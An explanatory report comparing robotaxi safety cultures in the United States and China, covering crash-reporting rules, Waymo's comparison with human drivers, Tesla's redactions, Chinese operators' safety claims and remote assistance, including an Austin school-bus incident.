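# Do driverless vehicle deployments reveal different safety cultures in the United States and China?

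## What is a safety culture, and which driverless fleets can be compared?

A robotaxi is a ride-hailing car that software drives, sometimes with a human safety driver on board and increasingly without one. Companies from the United States and China run thousands of them on public streets. Because the cars carry paying passengers in ordinary traffic, and sometimes crash or stall there, outsiders can partly see how each company and government handles risk. An organisation's safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that decide how it treats risk, especially when safety conflicts with speed or cost. The question here is whether the two countries differ in these habits and not only in their rules. The comparison covers only civil systems. Armies also operate driverless vehicles and drones, but they do so in secrecy and for such different purposes that a taxi company's behaviour is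 a poor guide to theirs.

### An idea from the nuclear industry

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its first report on the Chernobyl disaster. The term spread through the nuclear industry before anyone had defined it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues, "as an overriding priority", as much attention as they deserve.

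Attitudes are hard to inspect, so the group treated them as the hidden cause of visible behaviour and looked for the behaviour. It predicted that every organisation would respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of awkward questions, such as whether required reports reach the regulator on time and what an operator would do if a step in a written procedure looked like a mistake.

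Chernobyl itself is the best worked example, and the IAEA group reviewed it again in 1992. The operators had planned a test at 700 megawatts of thermal power. When they could not get the reactor back up to that level, they changed the test on the spot and ran it at 200 instead of halting. They "did not stop and think", the group wrote. But the reactor also had a design flaw. In some configurations, its emergency shutdown could briefly raise the power instead of cutting it. Staff at Ignalina, a Soviet plant in Lithuania, had found this flaw in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised design changes, but made none. The group concluded that safety culture was deficient throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants. This use of the term is broad because it includes national law and the regulator. The narrower sense, which covers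 only values and habits, leaves room to ask whether law or incentives produced a given behaviour.

The psychologist James Reason applied the idea beyond nuclear reactors. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) distinguishes what an organisation is (its members' beliefs about safety) from what it has (its structures, practices and controls). Practices are easier to change than beliefs, and Reason thought that new practices could in time change beliefs. Industries with strong safeguards have too few accidents to learn from. Commercial aviation, for example, had seen about one fatal accident per million departures for 25 years, so differences between years were mostly chance. Companies in such industries have to learn from near misses and small faults, which managers hear about only if the people involved admit to them. Reason used the term "reporting culture" for an organisation where people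 are willing to do so.

People do not admit mistakes to someone who will punish them for it. A reporting culture therefore needs a just culture, in which everyone understands which acts deserve discipline. Reason (2000) thought that a just culture had to be built early. Deciding which acts deserve discipline can be hard. Reason's 1998 paper describes three technicians who each miss a crack in an aircraft's fuselage. The first used the proper work stand and bright lights. The second did not bother with them and walked underneath with a torch. The third also used a torch, but only because the stand was broken, there were no lights and the aircraft was about to leave. The last two broke the same rule, but in the third case most of the fault lies with the company.

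Reason's full scheme, which Sophia's *Elements of a Safety Culture* sets out for students, also includes a learning culture and a flexible culture. An organisation with a learning culture draws the right lessons from its reports and acts on them. In a flexible culture, authority moves during an emergency to whoever understands the problem best, whatever their rank. At a robotaxi company, that could mean letting a night-shift worker who sees a dozen cars malfunctioning halt the fleet without first calling a director.

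### Signs that an outsider can look for

Translated to robotaxis, all this comes down to five kinds of behaviour. One is volunteering bad news. The IAEA asked whether plant staff reported errors "even when no detrimental effect is apparent"; the equivalent is an operator that publishes a software fault before anyone outside has noticed it. Another is stopping when unsure, as when managers pull cars off flooded roads, or postpone a launch, while the evidence is still ambiguous and the revenue is still coming in. (A single car that freezes at a junction does not count. That is a design choice or a malfunction, and no evidence of cautious management.)

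A company should also give regulators a full account of what happened. The IAEA wanted relations between plant and regulator to be "frank, open and yet adequately formal". After a crash, that means handing over the complete video, including the seconds after the impact, even if a shorter clip would answer the regulator's question. The company should then fix the cause by finding out why the software misread the scene and correcting every car that runs it. Dismissing one remote worker or closing one street to its cars addresses only the single event. Finally, outsiders should be able to check the company's work, whether they are researchers with access to the underlying data or auditors with the right to publish what they find.

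Any of these can mislead. A crash report that the law requires is mainly evidence about the law. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a company was candid or cautious against its own interests and without being compelled.

### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into levels of automation. At Level 2 the car steers and keeps its distance on a motorway while a human watches the road; if the software misses a stopped lorry, the human has to brake. At Level 3 the person behind the wheel can read while the car drives itself through a traffic jam, but must take over when the system signals, for instance when the jam clears. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as one mapped part of a city in ordinary weather.

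Robotaxis are meant to operate at Level 4, but their crash records are less informative about the software when a safety driver is on board. If the car drifts towards a parked van and the safety driver grabs the wheel, there is no crash to count, and nobody finds out what the software would have done alone.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. In a left turn across traffic, the ADS tracks oncoming cars, selects a gap, and controls the steering and brakes. When it cannot continue a trip, it should bring the car to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. For example, a robotaxi that loses a sensor might pull into a side street and switch on its hazard lights. Stopping in a live traffic lane can also qualify, even if the car blocks an ambulance.

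Workers can help a driverless car from a distance in two ways. In remote assistance, the worker gives advice while the ADS does the steering and braking. For example, when a car stops at traffic cones that its software cannot interpret, a worker looks at the camera feed and confirms that the left lane is open. In remote driving, the worker controls steering, braking and acceleration directly, for example to move a stranded car away from the exit of a fire station. A half-second delay on the data link could cause a collision in remote driving but hardly matters in remote assistance.

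### The fleets

In the United States, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is far ahead of Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. The large Chinese operators are Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, and two specialist firms, Pony.ai and WeRide. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* reported in June 2026 on an index that put Waymo first and the three Chinese services next, ahead of Tesla. The ranking is commercial. Autonomous operations, scale and revenue make up 70% of the score, and "safety transparency" is one of three factors that make up the rest.

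*China And The U.S. Are Racing To Deploy Robotaxis* (Nedelea, 2025) described a few dozen Tesla cars with safety drivers on board. By June 2026, Tesla had driverless cars in three Texas cities. At that time, Zoox was offering free rides in Las Vegas in a purpose-built pod with no driver's seat.

The Chinese companies' latest figures come from their third-quarter results. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, summarised Baidu's, which covered driverless service in Shenzhen and Dubai and tests in London and Hong Kong. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), an unaudited stock-exchange filing, set a target of 3,500 robotaxis by the end of the year. WeRide's equivalent filing, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), put its Level 4 fleet at about 4,100, but that total includes vehicles such as buses and street sweepers. Two Chinese press articles add information on where WeRide operates (凤凰网, *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？*,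 2026) and on whether Apollo Go can repeat its Wuhan operation elsewhere (虎嗅网, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？*, 2026).

| Operator | Robotaxis | Where | Use | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,500 | 11 US cities | Over 500,000 paid rides a week | Axios, June 2026 |
| Tesla | 69 registered in Texas | Austin, Houston, Dallas | – | Axios, June 2026 |
| Zoox | – | Las Vegas | Free rides | Nedelea, November 2025 |
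| Apollo Go | Not disclosed; over 1,000 in late 2025 | 30 cities worldwide, tests included | About 34 million km in the third quarter | 杨, November 2026; Nedelea for the older fleet figure |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai and others; Zagreb | 23 rides per car per day in Shenzhen (February) | Pony AI, September 2026; 虎嗅网 for rides |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Zurich, Singapore and others | 21 rides per car per day in China | WeRide, October 2026; 凤凰网 for foreign locations |

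Waymo's figures work out to about 20 rides per car per day, close to the daily rates from Pony.ai and WeRide. All three are working taxi services whose cars are used about equally heavily, so they can reasonably be compared. Tesla's and Zoox's fleets are too small to affect any statistics much, but how the two companies behave towards regulators can still be informative.

The totals are less comparable than the daily rates. Baidu's cumulative figure of over 390 million autonomous km by the end of October 2026 includes driving with a safety driver on board. 虎嗅网 pointed out that some of Baidu's 30 cities are at the testing stage, some carry passengers and only some have a fully driverless commercial service. The headline fleet counts from Pony.ai and WeRide also combine cars with and without a safety driver. ChinaTalk's *Is China Cooking Waymo?* describes the same problem with mileage across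 the industry and compares rides instead, with about 20 million for Waymo by early 2026 and 26 to 34 million for the three Chinese services. Part of the Chinese range is guesswork, since the WeRide estimate of 3.7 to 9 million rides assumes 1,000 cars making 10 to 25 trips a day for a year.

Two further mismatches affect any comparison between countries. About 600 of WeRide's robotaxis, roughly a quarter, are in the Middle East, so not all of a Chinese company's fleet necessarily operates under Chinese rules. Waymo also has such a large share of the American robotaxis that American robotaxi habits are largely the habits of one company.

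### What outsiders do not see

The hardest problem is that outsiders see only the behaviour that someone discloses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two fleets drive the same distance on similar streets. Fleet A has 100 incidents, and the public hears of half of them. Fleet B has 200, and the public hears of one in ten. The public then knows of 50 incidents for A and 20 for B, so B looks two and a half times safer even though it had twice as many incidents. The number of known incidents depends on both how many occur and what share is disclosed, and an outsider can't separate the two from the count alone.

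The IAEA group of nuclear experts that coined "safety culture" was itself misled by incomplete information. Its 1986 report relied on the Soviet account of Chernobyl, which put nearly all the blame on the operators, and repeated the false claim that they had broken a ban on sustained running below 700 megawatts. The Soviet experts had also left out the flaw in the shutdown system, and the IAEA group later admitted that its first account would have been different had it known about the flaw. Withholding information also did harm within the Soviet Union. Reason quotes a Soviet nuclear engineer who recalled that for 35 years the country's power stations had not told one another about accidents, so everything seemed safe and reliable.

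Today's robotaxi companies are far less closed than that, but their disclosure is patchy and doesn't divide neatly by country. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide all report to investors in the United States and Hong Kong, but only Pony.ai and WeRide publish a fleet size. The count of 69 cars for Tesla comes from a Texas state database.

Wuhan is a more serious case. Apollo Go stopped taking paid bookings across the city after a number of its cars broke down in late March 2026, and later resumed in some areas. Baidu did not mention Wuhan in its third-quarter account of its robotaxi progress. According to 虎嗅网, local officials explained in reply to a resident's enquiry that the cars were doing road tests in one district before a phased return to commercial service.

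The day after Baidu published those results, its chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit that robotaxis have a safety record about ten times better than human drivers'. 凤凰网's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026) reported the claim without giving a crash count, defining a crash or describing the human drivers in the comparison. He may well be right, but readers can't check the claim from that article.

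## What do robotaxi companies in each country publish about crashes?

Readers can start checking a claim like Robin Li's about an American fleet with a spreadsheet of crash reports that the federal government updates every month. The reports are required by the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, first issued in 2021. It requires about a hundred named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Because companies face fines if they fail to report, the fact that they report reveals less about their safety culture than what each one adds to the public file or tries to keep out of it.

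### What American operators have to report

The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It defines a crash as any impact with another road user or with property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A robotaxi counts as involved even without contact if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. The order applies if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it also covers crashes that happen just after the software hands control to a human.

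Companies have five calendar days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. They report lesser crashes by the 15th of the next month, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the robotaxi hit something or crashed on its own. The time limit starts when the company hears an allegation from any source, including a news report, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. A late, incomplete or false report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

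The 2025 amendment loosened these reporting requirements. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies no longer file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, two companies no longer describe the same crash unless their information differs, and minor crashes now need to be reported only above a damage threshold. The amendment also removed a one-day deadline. NHTSA mainly wanted to stop receiving reports of human drivers bumping into stationary robotaxis.

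That leaves a small gap. If a driver taps a robotaxi at a red light and does $800 of damage, and the passenger complains of a sore neck but never goes to hospital, the order as worded doesn't require anyone to report it. The bigger gap is near misses, which Reason wanted companies to learn from. Several people asked NHTSA to widen the order in 2026, but the agency refused, replying in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that reports of near misses would add to the industry's burden.

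NHTSA's public file lists the company, the model, the month, the type of road and what the car hit, and includes a written account of the crash. NHTSA removes personal details, the exact day and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was inside its permitted operating conditions, and the written account. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the request is justified, and the text stays hidden in the meantime.

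The file doesn't include mileage, so nobody can turn its crash counts into rates. In November 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) described eight crashes in the two months since Tesla launched a service with its purpose-built Cybercab. Eight crashes would be alarming over 100,000 miles but quite good over ten million. NHTSA declined in May 2026 to start collecting mileage. It called the order an early-warning system for defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could ask for mileage when it opened an investigation. It also declined to have the reports independently verified. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would reopen both questions.

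### What California adds

California has collected crash and mileage figures from driverless vehicle companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes how the state's system worked at the time. The Department of Motor Vehicles published crash reports. It also published each company's mileage and disengagements (the occasions when automated driving had to stop and a human took over), but companies stopped reporting these to the department once they moved from testing to commercial deployment. The Public Utilities Commission then required any company carrying passengers to report its miles, trips and collisions every quarter.

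Outsiders could use these figures to check companies' claims. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, had announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over their first million driverless miles. Chen and Shladover used the public data to compare crashes per mile in San Francisco. They found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than Uber's human drivers but that Cruise's crashed more often, contrary to Cruise's claim. They also suspected that the study behind Cruise's human benchmark had counted some crashes twice, which would make human drivers look worse than they were. They acknowledged that their samples were too small to settle whether the driverless cars or the human drivers were safer.

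### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its national driverless mileage. Its public data page covers 271.3 million miles (437 million km) in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The page lists the federal report number of every crash it counts, so researchers can look up the original reports. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent.

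The human crash rate is harder to calculate than Waymo's. Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and official traffic estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude motorways. Then they adjust for location, because robotaxis spend more of their time in busy districts than the average car does. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, their overall rate is three. The benchmark for a robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving downtown would be five.

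Robotaxi and human crash rates also need to use the same definition of a crash. Robotaxi companies have to report scrapes that human drivers wouldn't normally report to the police, so Waymo focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which appear in both company and police records. It counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that covers 100 miles and then hits a human-driven car has the same crashed-vehicle rate as those drivers, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with their rate of one crash per 200 miles.

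NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes involving only human drivers, so Waymo scales up the human rate to include them. This correction doesn't change the result very much. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. It is still the easiest part of the method to criticize, because the estimate is national and reporting habits vary from city to city. Waymo applies no such correction to airbag crashes, where its advantage is also 82%, or to serious injuries.

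The choice of city matters more. Waymo's injury rate is fairly steady, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five places, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, Waymo's rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles. The difference also varies by crash type. The data page shows 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

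An attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat than the average human driver, since that average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone, and the average human-driven car is older than a Waymo. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed this objection using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Compared with recent models only, Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo also pools all its software versions, so years of good driving could mask a bad recent update. On its page, Waymo says the federal order covers every crash with an alleged injury, which was not quite true of the sore neck at the red light. The effect is probably small, since a light knock to a car covered in sensors easily costs more than $1,000.

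The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers went through the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 by hand and removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes. Of the 736 that remained, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is almost the same as Waymo's own figure. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

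IIHS used its own method, but both the crash reports and the mileage came from Waymo, and a senior IIHS researcher praises the company's openness on Waymo's page. Still, a company that hid injury crashes would break federal law, and police reports and lawsuits could contradict it. The finding that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers is about as solid as it can be when the company holds the data. IIHS couldn't do a similar calculation for Zoox or any other operator because none of them gave it their mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

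### Tesla under the same order

Tesla reports crashes to the same regulator as Waymo, on the same form, but for most of a year the public learned much less from its reports. By February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes from a service that began with about a dozen cars. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* explains that Tesla had withheld every written account of what happened by marking it confidential, and that no other company with automated driving systems did so. Tesla had argued that disclosure would harm it financially because competitors could use the accounts to judge its progress.

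In May 2026, Tesla filed new versions with the text restored. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also covered the release. In seven of the 17 crashes up to March 2026, someone else ran into a Tesla that was stationary or creeping forward. In eight others, the Tesla hit an object such as a chain, a kerb or an electricity pole, and a remote worker was driving in two of those. Of the remaining two crashes, one involved a dog and the other involved a car reversing the wrong way out of a parking aisle. Two people had minor injuries, and one of them went to hospital.

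The hidden accounts were mostly harmless to Tesla, and some would have helped it. The secrecy looks more like the result of treating safety information as commercial property by default than a cover-up of anything in particular. The accounts of robotaxi crashes seem to have stayed public since. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later said they had sought medical care.

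Tesla has been less open about driver assistance, where a human is supposed to supervise. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 such crashes reported for July 2026, four of them fatal. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two 2025 cases in which a Tesla stopped in a live motorway lane and another vehicle hit it from behind, killing the Tesla's driver. In both crash reports, Tesla had redacted all three items that the order allows companies to keep confidential. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also reported that records were redacted. Tesla uses the wider confidentiality rules as well. In March, its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked NHTSA not to disclose material that Tesla had submitted about eight reported incidents.

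Tesla publishes safety statistics for its cars. In a letter that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) released in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized these statistics, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation. Tesla's chief financial officer had reportedly called a car using Full Self-Driving, its supervised driver-assistance system, "10x safer" than a human-driven one. According to the letter, Tesla supported such claims by counting its own crashes only when an airbag went off, then comparing them with human crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, a broader group that includes milder accidents. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet. And it left out any crash that happened more than five seconds after the system switched off, although the federal order covers crashes up to 30 seconds after.

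Crash disclosure by American companies ranges from Waymo's downloadable files to Tesla's redacted reports. Both companies are subject to the same law, which sets a minimum and lets each company decide whether to disclose more.

### What Chinese operators say, and to whom

Chinese operators must report serious crashes too. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), China's lead regulator of vehicle products, issued national rules for road tests and trial services with two other ministries in 2021. An operator has 24 hours to tell the provincial and city authorities about a crash that kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle, compared with NHTSA's five days. But the reports go to officials, and there appears to be no public file of them. Neither country keeps a central public record of autonomous testing, according to ChinaTalk, but the United States does have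 one for crashes.

Outsiders therefore depend on journalists, bystanders with phones and whatever the companies choose to announce. Stock-exchange filings don't supply the missing information because they are written to inform investors about finances, and a crash that injures a cyclist may have no visible effect on revenue. Baidu's third-quarter results gave the distance Apollo Go had driven and added that the service was "maintaining an excellent safety record", as Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reported.

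Gasgoo's report of Li's speech gives no evidence for "10 times" either, but the figure is within the range that Waymo could truthfully claim for its own cars, from between five and six times safer than human drivers if it counted all injury crashes to about 19 times safer if it counted only serious ones. "10 times" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies which crashes it covers. A Tesla executive used the same multiple for a product that still needs a human watching the road, so this vagueness is not especially Chinese. The difference is that Tesla's critics had a published method to examine and a federal definition to compare it with.

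Pony.ai and WeRide make narrower claims. The Wire China reported in early 2026 that Pony.ai's vehicles had covered 60 million km without a major accident, and that WeRide counted more than 2,300 days of safe public operation. The count of days is the weaker claim because it doesn't measure how far the cars drove. The average human driver in Waymo's benchmark has about one injury crash every 460,000 km. If each car covered 200 km a day, one car would take about 2,300 days to drive that far, while a fleet of a thousand would take two or three days.

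There is a little outside evidence about the safety of Chinese robotaxis. The Wire China reported that Pony.ai pays half as much to insure each vehicle as a typical taxi costs to insure. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so the lower premium is some evidence of safety, though the figure comes from Pony.ai and premiums also depend on things like the size of the contract. The German consultancy P3 tested several services and rated Pony.ai and WeRide nearly level with Waymo in most categories. It found Baidu's performance more variable, with more interventions by safety drivers. Steven Shladover, the Berkeley engineer who co-wrote the San Francisco comparison, was more critical, saying that data from the Chinese companies that had tested in California "did not inspire confidence about safety". He also recalled a demonstration ride in which one company had its car drive aggressively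 to impress investors. That is one expert's recollection of early tests, and the cars now in Guangzhou or Shenzhen may be much better.

California also offers something close to a controlled comparison, because NHTSA's order names the American subsidiaries of Baidu's Apollo, Pony.ai and DiDi among the companies that must report crashes. If a Pony.ai car hit a cyclist, the crash would have to appear in a public file within a couple of months if it happened in Fremont, but not if it happened in Guangzhou. According to Electrek, Tesla was the only operator to redact every account of a robotaxi crash, so any reports that the Chinese subsidiaries filed in that period were more open than Tesla's. On this evidence, much of the gap in crash data between the two countries comes from what each government publishes. The United States has now banned Chinese automated driving software, so there will be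 little new data for this comparison.

Law only partly explains the difference in what companies publish. Nothing prevents Baidu from posting a table of injury crashes on its website, as Waymo does with its mileage. If Baidu's record is as good as Li says, it has a strong commercial reason to do so, particularly while it is asking foreign cities for permission to operate.

### What 60 million km without a major accident can prove

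If major accidents happen at random, at a constant average rate per kilometre, Pony.ai's record of none in 60 million km implies with 95% confidence that its true rate is no higher than one per 20 million km. Over a distance in which *m* accidents are expected on average, the chance of having none is e<sup>−*m*</sup>, which is about 5% when *m* = 3. If Pony.ai's true rate were higher than three per 60 million km, it would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

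Whether that is impressive depends on what counts as major. The table applies rates for American human drivers to the same distance. The first two rates come from Waymo's benchmark, and the third is the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024.

| If "major accident" means | Average American driver has one per | Expected in 60 million km | Chance of none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
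| A crash with any injury | 0.43 million km | 141 | Practically zero |
| A crash with a serious injury or death | 7.7 million km | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| A death | 134 million km | 0.45 | 64% |

If Pony.ai means that nobody was hurt at all, its cars are at least 40 times better than the benchmark, which would be astonishing. If it means that nobody was seriously hurt, they are at least two and a half times better, which is still good. If it only means that nobody died, the claim proves almost nothing, because ordinary human drivers would also have no deaths about two times in three. In China's regulations on workplace accidents, "major accident" applies only to those that kill at least ten people, seriously injure at least 50 or cost at least 50 million yuan. Pony.ai presumably counts less severe accidents too, but its definition is unclear.

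The upper limit also depends on how many of the 60 million km were driven without a safety driver. If, as a hypothetical example, safety drivers were on board for 50 million km, the software would have driven only 10 million km alone, and the upper limit would rise to one accident per 3.3 million km. Even if "major" meant serious injury, the record would no longer show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

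The American rates are only a stand-in, since Chinese cities have different traffic and probably different crash rates. A proper test would need a local benchmark like the one Waymo uses. But the American rates still give a rough idea of the distance required. To show that its cars caused ten times fewer deaths than the average American driver, a company would need to drive about four billion km without a death, and no company is close to that. Waymo has driven seven times as far as Pony.ai had, but it still publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has too few miles to detect a difference.

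Injuries, however, are common enough to count. Over Apollo Go's 390 million km, average drivers in Waymo's benchmark would have had about 900 injury crashes. If Li is right, and if the same benchmark roughly holds in China, Apollo Go should have had about 90. Baidu presumably knows the real number and could settle the argument by publishing it, along with its definition of an injury crash and the share of kilometres that were driverless.

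## How much do remote staff do when a driverless car needs help?

Robotaxi companies employ office staff, sometimes on another continent, to help cars that get stuck, so a kilometre driven with nobody in the driver's seat may still have involved a person. These staff only give advice at most American companies, but they drive the cars remotely at Baidu's centre in Wuhan and occasionally at Tesla.

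### From the stuck car to the office and back

The most detailed accounts of what remote staff do come from letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. His office published them in a single file, which opens with the letter from Aurora, a driverless lorry company (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026).

Suppose a Waymo car meets a lorry unloading in its lane. The car's software requests help, and Waymo's system passes the request to an available worker certified for that type of question. The worker looks at the scene and suggests a path around the lorry. The software checks the suggestion against its current sensor data, then follows it, waits or rejects it. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange takes seconds, and the worker then returns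 to a pool to wait for the next request. Nobody watches the cars between requests. The software stays in charge throughout, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

Tesla's process starts in a similar way. A request joins a queue, and a worker can suggest a new route, reboot a system or nudge the car a short distance. If all of that fails, the worker may take direct control and steer the car while watching the video. According to Tesla's letter, this can begin only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and the car can't go faster than 10 mph while the worker is in control.

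### Delay, lost links and queues

In remote driving, each correction requires video to travel to the worker and a command to travel back. If each trip takes 250 milliseconds, the command arrives half a second after the scene it responds to, not counting the worker's reaction time. In half a second a car covers about 45 cm at 2 mph, 2.2 metres at 10 mph and 7 metres at 50 km/h. Markey (2026), in the letter that opened the inquiry, cited research in which a delay of only 300 milliseconds made people drive worse.

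Tesla's speed limit therefore makes sense, but cars can still crash at low speed. In Houston, a remote worker took over a Tesla that had stopped on a dead-end street, drove it up a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, counted two earlier incidents involving Tesla's remote drivers, in July 2025 and January 2026.

A lost connection is easier to handle in remote assistance than in remote driving, because the software never stopped driving. Waymo's cars can carry on until they find somewhere to pull over, and Motional's make a controlled stop. If the link to a remotely driven car fails halfway through a manoeuvre, the software must take over again in a situation it has already failed to handle. It can usually just brake if the car is moving at walking pace, but stopping in moving traffic may be dangerous.

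There may also be too few staff when many cars need help at the same time. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough when requests are spread out. But if 1,600 cars requested help at once, roughly the number that stalled during a power cut in December 2025, each worker would have about 23 cars to handle. At 30 seconds per car, the last ones would wait more than 11 minutes, possibly in a traffic lane.

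Remote drivers would clear such a queue more slowly, because driving one car takes a worker's full attention. They may not be able to help at all if the fault that stops the cars also affects their connection to the cars. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that police suspected a system failure when Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan in March 2026.

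### The school bus in Austin

Remote assistance can also fail when the link works but the advice is wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of the best-documented case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which in Texas means drivers in both directions must stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

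The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver went past. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then answered no. The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

The software had stopped correctly, and the remote worker made things worse. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but that safeguard works best when the software can check the advice. For example, sensors can detect a parked van in the path a worker suggests. In Austin, the car requested help with something its software couldn't determine, so it had no good basis for overruling the answer. A more cautious design could have required a second opinion before the car moved, or kept it stopped if there was any doubt about a school bus.

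Simple human error is the most plausible explanation, and moving every worker to the United States wouldn't prevent it. Markey's staff wondered whether the worker lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Both look unlikely, because the worker was in Michigan, not in Waymo's overseas centres, and a picture a fraction of a second old would still have shown the stop arms.

Better software might prevent such incidents, but a recent update evidently didn't solve the problem. A month before the January incident, Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 cars for the update, after repeated reports of its cars passing school buses. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further case in Austin on 25 March. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause of the January incident. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*,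 expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

After a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, a worker at the same centre in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### What seven companies told a senator

Markey sent his 14 questions on 3 February 2026. He asked what remote staff may do, where they work, how the company screens and trains them, how long messages take, how often cars need help and whether remote staff had contributed to any crash. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of its remote staff were in the Philippines. The answers appear in the letters and in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which adds figures the companies supplied later.

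| Company | Where remote staff work | Reported delay | Can they drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians, one way) | No, apart from an unused 2 mph prompt |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
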